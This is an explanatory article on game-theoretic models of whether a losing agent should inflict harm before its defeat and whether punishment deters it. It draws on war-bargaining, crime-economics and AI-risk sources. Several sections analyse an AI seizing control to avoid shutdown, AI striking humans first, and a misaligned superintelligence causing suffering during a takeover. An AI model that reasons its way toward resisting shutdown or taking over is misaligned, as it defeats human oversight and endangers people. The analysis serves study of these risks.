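# Harm before defeat: whether a weaker agent with opposed goals should inflict suffering early, and whether punishment can deter it

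## The strategic situation and its terms

Harm before defeat is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its goals and beliefs, and in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An agent here means anything that acts in pursuit of goals, such as a person, an army, a government or a computer program. In this problem, an agent expects to be overpowered by a stronger one with very different goals, but still has some time to act. The first question is whether it would be rational for the weaker agent to spend that time inflicting suffering. The second is whether the stronger agent's threat to punish it after the defeat can prevent the harm, or outweigh harm already done.

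The weaker agent is the one that expects to lose, and the stronger agent is the one that will probably win and then decide the loser's fate. The labels refer to the expected outcome, so the weaker agent may start with the larger army. If it foresees its decline, it may have a reason to act early. The weaker agent may harm the stronger agent itself or anyone whose welfare the stronger agent cares about.

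### A game in three steps

The weaker agent moves first. It can do harm only for a limited time, the harm window, and it chooses how much harm, if any, to do in that time. Front-loading means doing as much harm as possible before defeat, instead of waiting, hiding or building up strength. A contest follows, which the stronger agent probably wins, and the winner decides how to treat the loser. If the stronger agent wins, it may leave the weaker one alone, disable it, destroy it or make it suffer. It makes this choice after the harm has occurred, when nothing can undo it.

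Suppose the weaker agent can do one unit of harm a day for 100 days and values each unit at 1. It faces a 0.9 chance that the stronger agent will defeat and punish it, and a 0.1 chance of getting away.

The value of 1 is a *utility*, a number that expresses how much an agent prefers one outcome to another. An agent can place high utility on a stranger's welfare or a stranger's pain, as well as on its own pleasure or profit. The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A rational agent, in the usual technical sense, takes the action with the highest expected value. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, applies this standard to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's. The standard concerns only whether choices serve an agent's goals, however vile, so finding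 that cruelty would be rational for some agent does not justify it.

The baseline, set at zero, is the case in which the weaker agent does no harm, loses, and suffers nothing beyond the defeat. If it does harm on all 100 days and the punishment would reduce its payoff by P, its expected value is 100 − 0.9 × P. A punishment of 50 leaves it with 100 − 45 = 55, so it does the harm. A punishment of 200 leaves it with 100 − 180 = −80, so it refrains. The two choices have equal expected value when P is about 111. The maximum P depends on how much the winner can still take from a beaten opponent. The calculation assumes that the stronger agent spares a weaker agent that has done no harm, and that doing harm doesn't change the odds of defeat. Either assumption could fail in a real conflict.

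So far the punishment has been a fixed number, but the stronger agent also chooses whether to punish. An *equilibrium* is a set of plans, one for each agent, such that neither agent could do better by changing only its own plan. Suppose punishment reduces the weaker agent's payoff by 200, and carrying it out reduces the stronger agent's payoff by 5. In one equilibrium, the stronger agent plans to punish any harm and the weaker agent refrains. The weaker agent would lose by switching, and the stronger agent loses nothing by planning a punishment that it never has to carry out. In another equilibrium, the weaker agent does harm for all 100 days and the stronger agent plans never to punish.

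*Backward induction* helps to choose between them. It means working out what the agent who moves last would actually do, then reasoning back one step at a time. At the last step the stronger agent has won, the harm is over, and punishing would lower its payoff by 5 and gain it nothing, so it doesn't punish. The weaker agent foresees this and uses the whole window. The equilibrium in which the threat works therefore depends on a plan that the stronger agent would drop when the time came, unless something outside the game, such as its reputation with future opponents, made punishing worth the loss of 5.

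Clifton points out that rational agents need not end up in an equilibrium, because each may be wrong about the other's plan. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and driving on can be the best choice for each driver who thinks the other is likely enough to swerve. The weaker agent might likewise bet that no punishment will come, while the stronger agent bets that its threat will work and commits to carrying it out. Both bets can be reasonable given the evidence each side has, but together they lead the weaker agent to inflict harm and the stronger agent to punish it.

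### Opposed and strictly opposed goals

Two agents have opposed goals when much of what one wants is bad by the other's standards, though some outcomes may be worse for both. Suppose, in the same example, that the stronger agent is certain to win and loses 1 unit of utility for each unit of harm. Each cell gives the weaker agent's utility and then the stronger agent's.

| Opposed goals | Stronger agent does not punish | Stronger agent punishes |
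|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent refrains | 0, 0 | −200, −5 |
| Weaker agent does harm for 100 days | 100, −100 | −100, −105 |

The agents disagree about harm, which is worth 100 to one and −100 to the other. Yet both prefer restraint without punishment (0, 0) to harm with punishment (−100, −105). Clifton calls an outcome like the second "costly conflict" because there is another outcome that every agent involved would prefer. When rational agents fail to reach a deal that would leave them all better off, Clifton argues, the main causes are private information about strength or resolve, an inability to make binding promises, and conflicting commitments that each side made without knowing the other's.

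Goals are strictly opposed when they rank all outcomes in exactly reverse order. Keep the stronger agent's utilities as they were, and give the weaker agent the exact reverse of them:

| Strictly opposed goals | Stronger agent does not punish | Stronger agent punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent refrains | 0, 0 | 5, −5 |
| Weaker agent does harm for 100 days | 100, −100 | 105, −105 |

No cell is better for both agents than any other, so they have nothing to trade. The punishment has also lost its sting. The weaker agent's own pain, which counted for 200 before, has vanished from the table, because the stronger agent is indifferent to that pain and a perfect opponent has to be indifferent wherever the stronger agent is. All that remains of the punishment is the 5 that it costs the stronger agent, and the weaker agent counts this as a gain. (The reversal has to cover gambles as well. Two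 agents that ranked certain outcomes in reverse order, but both disliked risk, could still agree to take a safe middling result over a coin toss.)

An agent with the second set of goals shows what Clifton calls pure spite, which means it behaves as though its aim were to minimise another agent's utility. Clifton thinks this is quite unlikely. An agent with ordinary aims can also have a little spite, meaning that it places some value on another agent's loss for its own sake. It still dislikes its own losses, but the damage to its opponent partly makes up for them, so it will accept more conflict than it otherwise would.

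### Three reasons for doing harm

The example doesn't specify why the weaker agent values a unit of harm at 1. It may want the harm itself, out of hatred or because suffering is one of its goals. In that case, the 1 is the value the agent places on the harm itself. It gains that value on the day it does the harm, and a later punishment can outweigh the gain but can't cancel it.

Harm can also be a by-product of fighting to win. The forum post *Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering* argues that a barely superhuman misaligned ASI (an artificial superintelligence with goals its makers did not intend) would cause more suffering in taking over than a vastly superhuman one. The vastly superhuman system might finish within hours or days, while the weaker one would have to fight a long war by crude methods. It might also keep people as labour or as material for tasks it could not yet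 do any other way, much as humans farm animals because they can't yet make the same products as cheaply without them.

The AI in that story eventually wins, so it is a poor model of an agent facing defeat, though the link between limited means and a longer, dirtier struggle may well still apply. A commenter objected that the argument does not apply to an AI that prefers humans to suffer. Someone replied that the struggle hardly matters to such an AI, since nearly all the suffering would come after its victory. An agent that expects to lose expects no such period, so it must do any harm it wants within the harm window.

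For an agent that harms only in order to win, the 1 stands for how much a day's fighting improves its chance of winning. If fighting can no longer change the result, the 1 shrinks towards zero, and so does the agent's reason to cause harm.

The agent may instead have no interest in the harm itself and use it for extortion, which means threatening harm that one would not otherwise do in order to collect a payment for refraining. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. By backward induction, Bob should refuse, because once he has refused, pressing the button would only cost Alice money. She has to convince him that she would press it anyway, and according to the essay, one way is to carry out part of the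 threat. An extortionist can therefore have a reason to do some harm early even if it takes no satisfaction in it.

In this game, punishment is a counterthreat. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat now costs Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000, so the damage she can do for each dollar she loses falls from $20 to $4.40.

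*Factors of extortion scenarios* separates extortion from trade and retaliation by comparing each with a default option, which might be what an agent would have done if it were pursuing its own aims. Trade leaves both sides better off than the default. An extortionist threatens to make the other side worse off than the default. Retaliation also hurts the other side, and usually the retaliator too, but only in response to a harmful or uncooperative act. Bob's button and the stronger agent's punishment are both retaliation by this test. The essay notes that the default can be hard to define. For example, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion of anyone who would not have helped, but most people regard it as legitimate.

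What an opponent can do about harm depends on why the agent inflicts it. To stop an agent that wants the harm for its own sake, the stronger agent has to make it expect a loss larger than its satisfaction. If the agent harms in order to win, showing that it cannot win may be enough. An extortionist gains nothing directly from carrying out its threats, so a known policy of refusing all demands may remove its motive. That policy would not affect an agent that wants the harm and demands nothing. An argument about punishment that is sound for one kind of weaker agent can therefore fail for another.

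### Origin of the question and the main positions

The question comes largely from work on suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a vast scale in the future. Sotala and Gloor (2017, *Informatica*) argued that several of these risks have a reasonable probability of occurring, and distinguished those that a superintelligent AI might prevent from those it might cause. *Research priorities for preventing threats* counts threats, whether in extortion or in an escalating conflict, among the most plausible ways such suffering could come about. It suggests that extortion may be prevented today mostly because it is illegal, and lists as an open problem how to ensure that punishment would still deter future agents once powerful AI has changed the circumstances.

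A related debate took place on LessWrong, an online forum that regularly discusses decision theory and AI. In 2010 a user called Roko proposed that a future AI might torture people who had imagined it but had not helped to build it, because the prospect of torture would push people to help. According to *Roko's basilisk*, the forum's reference page on the episode, most users rejected the argument. Their main objection, which used backward induction, was that once the AI exists, torturing people for past decisions is a waste of resources.

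Later discussions involved several AIs. In *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, one user argues against the forum's consensus and considers another user's objection that many possible AIs would threaten the same people with conflicting demands, so nobody could make an informed decision to obey any one of them. The post also imagines an AI that tortures people and then meets a rival friendly to them. If the torturer could expect to lose even a millionth of the space within its reach to that rival as a penalty, the torture would have to gain it at least as much to be worth doing. The user does not know whether it would, and adds that the two AIs might be too far apart to meet. The millionth is an invented figure with no case to check it against, but the scenario has the structure of the three-step game, in which an agent does harm, may later be defeated, and has to weigh the penalty beforehand.

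Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, guessed at a rule for dealing with agents that threaten others with the reverse of what those others value. The rule is to destroy such agents without using the same method on them. Under this rule, the winner would not punish an agent it had defeated.

There are four positions on what the two agents should do. The first is that the weaker agent should do its harm early, because the winner cannot undo harm already done and a later chance may never come. The second is that the threat of a severe enough punishment, if the weaker agent believes it, makes restraint the better choice even for an agent that values harm. The third is that deterrence fails against a completely opposed rival, which gains nothing from restraint and may not mind the penalty. The fourth is that the two should make a deal in which the stronger agent guarantees the weaker one something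 worth having after defeat and the weaker one holds back in return.

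## The case for doing harm before defeat

The simplest argument for doing harm early applies to an agent that values suffering for its own sake and expects to lose the power to cause it. Most agents hold back from harming others partly because they want to keep their allies, avoid revenge and go on dealing with the people they might have hurt. An agent that will lose everything in a month has none of these reasons. If the stronger agent will treat it the same way whatever it does, each day of restraint reduces the harm it can do without benefiting it in any way.

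In the example of the 100-day harm window, this amounts to setting the punishment at zero, so an agent that does harm every day ends up with 100 and one that starts on day 61 ends up with 40.

An agent that doesn't know when it will be defeated has another reason to act early. Suppose it can carry out a single large act of harm, worth 100 to it, on any day, and each day the stronger agent has a 5 per cent chance of disabling it first. Acting at once is worth 100, but waiting 30 days reduces the expected value to about 21, because the agent has only a 21 per cent chance of lasting that long. If it knew the date of its defeat, it could wait until the day before and lose nothing. So the case for acting early, rather than just at some point before defeat, requires either harm that adds up day by day or a deadline that the agent can't predict.

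The argument also applies only to an agent that wants to cause harm, because having nothing to lose removes the usual reasons against cruelty without supplying a reason for it. An agent that wants only territory needs a different reason for early violence, and the best-known one comes from the study of war.

### Fighting before a decline

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist Fearon asked why rational states ever fight. War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should be some division of the disputed prize that both prefer to fighting. One of Fearon's answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal that would suit both sides fails because one of them will later have no reason to keep the deal. This problem can arise from a power shift, a foreseen change in relative strength that leaves the declining side worse off if it waits.

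In Fearon's model, two sides divide a prize every period, forever. The rising side demands a share, and the declining side either accepts or goes to war. Whoever wins the war takes the whole prize from then on. Both sides value a prize less the later it arrives, and the *discount factor* is the fraction of its value that a prize keeps if it arrives one period later.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 per period, the discount factor is 0.9 and fighting a war reduces the weaker agent's payoff by 1. Holding the prize forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. The weaker agent has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now, but its chance falls to 0.1 from the next period onward. If it fights now, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

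From the next period on, a war would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to the weaker agent, so the stronger agent can demand the entire prize in every period and the weaker one would gain nothing by fighting. To prevent a war today, the stronger agent can offer at most today's prize, which is worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the weaker agent, while war now is worth 4, so it attacks.

The result is different if the weaker agent's chance of winning is already low. If that chance is 0.15, fighting now is worth 0.15 × 10 − 1 = 0.5, so peace is better as long as the stronger agent gives up more than half of today's prize. In this example, the weaker agent has reason to attack only if its present chance of winning is above 0.2.

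Under Fearon's general condition, the declining side attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, δ is the discount factor, and c is the declining side's cost of war. With δ = 0.9 and c = 1, a weaker agent whose chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.1 attacks, because 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31, which is greater than 0.01. If its chance will fall only from 0.15 to 0.1, it doesn't attack, because 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.85 = −0.04.

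Both agents could do better than this. Suppose war also reduces the stronger agent's payoff by 1, so that fighting now is worth 4 to each. An even split in every period would be worth 5 to each. The weaker agent would accept that split if it could rely on it, but the stronger agent will soon be able to demand everything, and no higher authority can hold it to the old terms. Fearon emphasises that war can happen this way even when both sides agree about who is stronger and each knows what the other wants. The declining side can prefer to fight now even if it doesn't fear a later attack, because the peace it would have to accept would be worse.

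The weaker agent has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight in the next period instead of giving in, the stronger agent would gain less from its new strength, and the weaker agent would have less reason to attack now. The stronger agent may also have an incentive to limit its growth or hand over some of its new strength to prevent an attack.

Fearon's example is the First World War. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon doesn't claim that this fear caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so their expected decline relative to Russia probably made them more willing to risk war.

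Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a more general condition. Bargaining fails if the shift in power in a single period is larger than the *bargaining surplus*, which is the part of the total prize left over after each side gets as much as it could win by fighting.

In the example, each side could get 4 by fighting now, which leaves a surplus of 2 out of 10. One period later, the stronger agent could get 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 by fighting. That is worth 7.2 today, or 3.2 more than it could get by fighting now. Because this gain exceeds the surplus of 2, the weaker agent attacks. Powell's condition allows for a more generous stronger agent than Fearon's does. Even if the stronger agent later took only the 8 it could win by force and left the other 2, peace would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to the weaker agent today, less than the 4 it could get by fighting now.

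The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. Suppose the weaker agent's chance of winning falls only from 0.5 to 0.46 by the next period. It could take the whole of today's prize and still fight tomorrow, when a war would be worth 0.46 × 10 − 1 = 3.6. That plan is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 4.24 today, so waiting one period is better than attacking at once.

Powell also differs from Fearon in assuming that war destroys a fraction of the prize. Fearon treats the losses from war as a fixed amount, which becomes trivial for very patient agents because they value the prize so highly over the long run. On Powell's assumption, a fall of 0.4 in the chance of winning leads very patient agents to war only if the war would destroy less than about 29 per cent of the prize. A weaker agent that could win only by ruining most of the prize would have no reason to start a war.

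An advantage to whoever strikes first can also lead to war. Fearon describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet repeatedly doesn't help them cooperate, since a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Powell treats this as another power shift, because an agent that talks instead of shooting gives the other the chance to shoot first.

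Powell describes another way war can start, without any shift in power. Guarding against an enemy uses resources in every period, and a state may prefer to gamble on one war that would end the expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. The same reasoning could lead a stronger agent to attack a weaker one early to avoid having to keep guarding against it. A weaker agent that foresaw this would expect to have less time in which it could do harm, and would have more reason to act first.

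None of these mechanisms requires either side to want the other to suffer. In the worked example, the value of 4 is a half chance of a prize worth 10, minus 1 for the cost of fighting. If the weaker agent had no chance of winning, war would be worth −1 to it. Fearon's condition includes the declining side's own cost of war but not its opponent's, so the opponent's pain makes no difference to the decision. The weaker agent might still cause enormous suffering if terror helped it to win. The bargaining account explains attacks meant to win, but it doesn't explain suffering inflicted for its own sake. It also doesn't apply where goals are strictly opposed, because then no deal is better than war for both sides.

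According to Fearon, a small state or group may fight a war it expects to lose in order to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. He gives Finland against the Soviet Union and the Chechens against Russia as possible examples. Such a reputation is useful only if the state or group survives its defeat or cares about others who might face the same enemy.

Some agents may have both kinds of motive, and even a modest amount of spite can lead them to start a war they would otherwise avoid. The agent with a 0.15 chance of winning expected 0.5 from war and at most 1 from peace. If it also valued the harm it would do during the war at 0.6, fighting would be worth 1.1 and it would attack.

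### Humanity as the declining side

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a possible conflict between humans and AGIs. Humanity is the declining side, so humans would be the weaker agent if they expected the AGIs to overtake them.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect a large and rapid power shift. AI systems improve as developers train them with more data and computing power, some abilities may appear suddenly, and AI systems may eventually speed up their own improvement. Humans who foresaw this couldn't trust an agreement made today, because the AI systems could demand better terms once they were stronger. Humans would then have a reason to attack while they still could, and AI systems that anticipated the attack might strike first.

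Some agreements the two sides might want would themselves shift power. If AI systems accepted an off-switch, they would let humans stop them from pursuing their goals. If humans allowed AI systems to improve themselves, they would be accepting their own decline. Even a compromise that permitted a little self-improvement would shift power a little.

Goldstein also expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. People have trouble measuring what AI systems can do, there has been no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from, and both sides would have reasons to bluff. If each side thought it had a 70 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy a tenth of the prize, each would expect fighting to yield 63 per cent of the original prize, so no division could satisfy both. An agent may therefore attack because it overrates its chances, even when an accurate estimate would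 have led it to settle.

The part of Goldstein's argument most directly relevant to suffering is about limits on war. Even enemies usually prefer a limited war to a total war, in which each tries to destroy the other completely. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same.

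Human enemies have sometimes reached that level of confidence without talking, by recognising the same natural stopping points. Goldstein takes this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who gave coastlines as an example. An army that stops at the water's edge makes its limit more obvious than one that stops halfway across a plain. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, so they and humans might lack any shared basis for sparing civilians or treating prisoners well. A war that began over power could then become far more brutal than either side wanted.

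Goldstein assumes that the AI systems have goals that conflict with human goals, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power, and that both sides act more or less rationally. The paper excludes AI systems vastly stronger than humans, because its model is of little use for a contest as uneven as one between people and ants. It therefore covers the period in which either side could still win, and gives no reason for the losing side to inflict suffering afterwards.

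The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to rival states instead of to humans and machines. It argues that war is a significant risk before any state develops a superintelligent AI, mainly because of commitment problems. A state that expected a rival to develop one first would be like the weaker agent whose chance of winning is about to collapse.

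### A model of an AI facing shutdown

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) asks when an AI would do better to seize control than to keep working under humans who might switch it off. In the model, the AI receives a reward for each step it keeps running. While under human control, it faces a fixed chance of permanent shutdown at each step. It can instead accept a one-time loss and take over, after which nobody can shut it down.

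The *confrontation incentive* is the value of taking over at once minus the value of never doing so. If the reward is 1 per step, it equals

−C + γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)),

where C is the cost of taking over, γ is the discount factor and p is the chance of shutdown in each step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, staying under human control is worth about 50.25 and taking over is worth 99 minus the cost. The AI gains by taking over if this costs less than 48.75, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, the limit is only 3.74. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 wouldn't take over even at no cost and with a 50 per cent chance of shutdown, because it cares too little about the future to give up one step's reward.

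Saklakov then adds a human authority that can either trust the AI or try to shut it down first. If the confrontation incentive is zero or higher, there is no stable peaceful equilibrium. The humans can see that the AI would lose nothing by betraying them, so they try to shut it down, and an AI that expects this has no reason to cooperate. If the incentive is negative, there is an equilibrium in which the humans trust the AI and it cooperates.

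This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that takeover always succeeds, that its cost and the chance of shutdown stay the same, and that the AI gains no strength by waiting. It also assumes that there is only one AI and one human authority, that they know each other's incentives but can't make a deal, and that the AI places no value on the welfare of the people it would overpower.

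The assumption that takeover always succeeds matters most here, since an agent that is sure to win doesn't expect defeat. Suppose that an attempt can fail, and that failure leaves the AI with nothing. With the discount factor of 0.99 and the 1 per cent chance of shutdown, even an attempt with no other downside would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 51 per cent. An AI that expected to lose would do better to stay under human control.

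But if the chance of shutdown rises to 50 per cent per step, cooperation is worth only about 2. A free takeover attempt with a 3 per cent chance of success is worth 2.97, so the AI should try it. Desperation can therefore make an attack rational for an AI that wants only to keep running, as long as the attack gives it some hope of doing so. If humans could make a believable promise never to shut the AI down, cooperation would be worth 100 and takeover at most 99, so the AI would have no reason to attack.

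The AI in Saklakov's model doesn't value harming people for its own sake. Like Fearon's declining state, it fights to secure its future. The model can help explain why the AI would seize control but not why it would torture anyone, and it doesn't estimate how much people would suffer during the takeover.

### Harm now or survival later

Saklakov's AI either acts at once or never acts, because waiting can't improve its position. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complicated if the AI became more capable over time. A real agent facing defeat might also be able to hide, recruit allies or build strength, and any effort it puts into doing harm can't go toward these.

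Suppose an agent can use one unit of effort either to cause 1 unit of harm now or to build strength, which raises its chance of survival by 0.01. If the agent values survival as much as 50 units of harm, building strength is worth 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 units, so causing harm now is better for the agent. If it values survival as much as 1,000 units, building strength is worth 10 units and is the better choice. The two options are equal when survival is worth 100 units.

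An agent that wants to cause suffering has a reason to value survival, because it could cause more suffering later. If it could do 1 unit of harm a day for 1,000 days after escaping defeat, escape would be worth 1,000 units of harm to it. A stronger desire for harm wouldn't change how it compares harm now with harm later, because valuing each unit twice as much would double the value of both. The choice depends on how much more harm it could do if it survived, and how much its effort can improve its odds of survival.

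The agent can divide its effort between survival and harm. Hiding might greatly improve its chances of survival at first and then help little. If survival is worth 1,000, the agent should keep hiding or building strength until another unit of effort would add less than 0.001 to its chance of survival, and then turn to harm. Doing harm from the start is the best plan only if survival is almost impossible or the agent would gain little by surviving.

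Open harm may also hasten defeat. Suppose an agent that does 1 unit of harm a day provokes a response that stops it after 10 days, while an agent that does 0.2 units a day goes unnoticed for 100 days. Over the 100 days, the first does 10 units of harm and the second does 20. An agent that cared only about total harm would therefore choose the lower daily rate.

A weaker agent that builds strength and resists may also prolong the struggle and the suffering that comes with it, as in the March 2026 argument about barely superhuman AI. By that argument, even if people were certain to lose control of AI eventually, it would be better to lose it later, when the systems could win without a long war.

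However, if a weak system rebelled and lost, the damage might frighten people into taking precautions that prevented all later attempts, so its rebellion could reduce suffering in the long run. Nobody knows how likely that response is. A very weak agent may also lose before it has time to do much harm. If long struggles cause the most suffering, the worst losing agent would be one strong enough to hold out for years.

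Wars, and the suffering they cause, can continue long after both sides have learned who is stronger. Powell cites figures that 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, whereas 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After a few years of civil war, both sides usually have a good idea of each other's abilities and determination. Powell argues that a commitment problem may explain such wars better than a lack of information does. In that case, the fighting continues because neither side can trust the other to honour a settlement.

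### Agents that nobody has noticed

The calculations so far involve only two sides. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) considers an agent that can't be sure who else is nearby. It begins with the Dark Forest argument that a civilisation should immediately strike any other it detects. Dam examined sixteen treatments of this decision and found that ten assumed a known set of players.

The agent in Dam's model wants to survive for as long as possible. It has located another agent and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. In one example, the other agent is a known aggressor that will attack in every step after the first, and each attack has a 0.99 chance of destroying its target. The deciding agent has a 0.9 chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks it, and its own strike has a 0.9 chance of destroying the aggressor. Over three steps, it is present at the start of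 2.63 steps on average if it strikes and 1.91 if it neither strikes nor collaborates. Striking is therefore better by about 0.72 steps if nobody else is involved.

There may also be a third party that the agent has not noticed. In the worst case for striking, the third party destroys the aggressor before the aggressor can attack, then protects the agent if it has held back and attacks the agent if it has struck. Holding back would give the agent close to 2.8 steps and striking close to 1.9, a difference of almost 0.9.

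Let w be the probability that an unnoticed third party intervenes. The expected gain from striking is 0.72 × (1 − w) and the expected loss is at most 0.9 × w. The two are equal when w is about 0.445. Up to that probability, striking is better whatever else the agent believes about the third party. Above it, at least one possible belief makes another course better. Striking can still be the right choice above 0.445. For instance, the agent could ignore the worst case if it had good reason to think that the third party would attack only the aggressor.

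The threshold falls to 0.398 if there are six steps after the first and to 0.039 if there are two hundred. This steep fall, which seems to leave hardly any case for striking over a long period, depends on a third party that could keep the agent almost perfectly safe. If no unnoticed agent would help, the thresholds are 0.471 for two later steps, 0.473 for six and 0.474 for two hundred. With six later steps, the threshold rises to 0.768 if third parties are too distant to respond to the agent's choice before the fifth.

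Unnoticed agents can also make striking more attractive. In another of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the agent's position to a weak attacker, which reaches it first. A much stronger attacker then decides that the agent may already be gone and uses its only attack elsewhere. The agent is present for an expected 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing. Dam concludes that facts about a known opponent aren't enough to settle the question, and doesn't recommend any one course.

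There is an exception for an agent that knows waiting and collaborating would both destroy it, but striking might not. It can't do worse by striking, whoever else may be nearby. Expecting to lose isn't enough. In the first example, the 0.445 threshold still applies even though the aggressor has a 99 per cent chance of success each time it attacks. If the agent knows it will die soon whatever it does, the wish to survive gives it no reason to choose one course over another.

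Dam also considers an agent that values damage instead of its own survival. Damage here means removing other agents' ability to do damage, which differs from causing suffering, but this agent resembles the cruel one that wants to inflict harm while it still can. If it knows which step will be its last, it loses nothing by striking then, because a reply can't prevent any later damage. An earlier strike might provoke a reply that cuts its time short. An agent that wants to do harm and knows when it will lose the ability may therefore do best to wait until the end to strike, provided that it doesn't care what the winner does to it afterwards.

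## The case for deterrence, and how punishment compares with harm already done

The case for deterrence depends on agents caring what a winner does to them after a defeat, and most do. If the weaker agent expects to lose more from punishment than it gains from doing harm, holding back serves its goals better, even if it enjoys cruelty.

### Becker's rule

The standard modern version of this idea comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more utility from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. In its simplest form, the rule is that a threat deters when

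p × P > G,

where p is the chance of punishment, P is the loss that the punishment would cause and G is the gain from the harm. In the example of the 100-day harm window, where p is 0.9 and G is 100, this gives the threshold of about 111 for P.

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham had published a similar rule in 1789, writing in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* that a punishment must always be large enough to "outweigh" the profit of the offence. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) credits Becker with stating the problem in formal economic terms and with treating the chance of catching offenders as something a government chooses.

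Becker thought that criminals might have the same basic motives as other people and differ only in what they stand to gain and lose. If the same is true of the weaker agent, the winner can deter it from cruelty by making sure it would lose more than it gains, without having to change its motives.

A stronger agent seems well placed to make punishment likely. In Becker's figures for seven major felonies in the United States in 1960, which he warned contained large errors, convictions were about 15 per cent of known offences. If the chance of punishment is 0.15, the penalty must be nearly seven times the gain to deter, compared with a little over 1.1 times if the chance is 0.9. Other things being equal, an agent that is almost certain to lose is therefore much easier to deter than a burglar who will probably get away.

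A winner that expects to last centuries can also keep punishing for as long as it likes. Even a mild penalty that harms the loser by 1 a day is enough to deter if it will last 112 days, since 0.9 × 112 = 100.8.

Long punishments have less effect on impatient agents. Suppose the weaker agent has a discount factor of 0.99 per day. At the start, it values doing harm on all 100 days at about 63. An endless penalty of 1 a day, beginning on day 101, would reduce its payoff by about 37, or 33 after allowing for its chance of escape, so it does the harm. The penalty would have to be nearly 2 a day to deter it. Becker suggested that young or insane offenders are probably harder to deter because they give less weight to future consequences.

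In principle, a more severe punishment can make up for a lower chance of receiving it. A 0.12 chance of a penalty of 1,000 and a 0.9 chance of a penalty of 133 both give an expected penalty of about 120. But Becker reported that people with experience as judges commonly believe certainty matters more than severity, and he explained this by supposing that offenders like taking risks. Judges and juries may also be unwilling to convict when the penalty is very harsh, so raising the penalty can lower the chance that anyone receives it. A winner might likewise be unwilling to carry out an extreme threat.

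### What counts as punishment

P is how much more the weaker agent will suffer if it does harm than if it holds back. Treatment it would get anyway after losing doesn't count as punishment, because holding back wouldn't prevent it.

The punishment ceiling is the most harm the winner can threaten beyond what it would inflict anyway. Suppose the worst treatment the winner could inflict would leave the loser 200 worse off than being left alone. If the winner plans to disable even a harmless loser, leaving it 66 worse off, the ceiling is 134. If the winner plans to destroy even a harmless loser, leaving it 140 worse off, the ceiling is only 60.

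With a ceiling of 60, the expected penalty is at most 0.9 × 60 = 54. An agent that does harm for all 100 days still comes out at least 46 ahead, so the threat fails. With a ceiling of 134, the expected penalty can be as high as 120.6, which is enough to deter the agent. The winner is equally powerful in both cases, but its ceiling is higher in the second because it would treat a harmless loser better.

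Governments also face limits on how much they can punish. Polinsky and Shavell's model caps a fine at the offender's wealth and a prison sentence at the offender's lifetime. If the harm exceeds the offender's wealth, even the largest possible fine deters too little.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) applies this point to people who cause accidents they can't pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a court order to pay $100,000 as though it were for $30,000, because no court can collect the rest. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it has only the $100 million to lose. In Shavell's model, someone who must pay for any accident they cause takes no precautions if their assets are low enough, and above that level they take more care the more they own. A weaker agent that expects to lose nearly everything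 in defeat is like the company with too few assets, and has even less reason to take care if it wants the harm.

How the winner assigns blame also affects how high the ceiling has to be. Suppose an accident would cause a loss of 100, and taking care costs 10 and lowers the chance of an accident from 0.3 to 0.1. Someone with assets of 40 who is careless expects to lose 0.3 × 40 = 12. If people must pay for every accident they cause, taking care costs this person 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 14, so carelessness is cheaper. If people must pay only when they have been careless, taking care costs 10 and is the better choice. Shavell proves in general that the rule against carelessness starts to work at a lower level of assets, because someone who takes proper care avoids liability.

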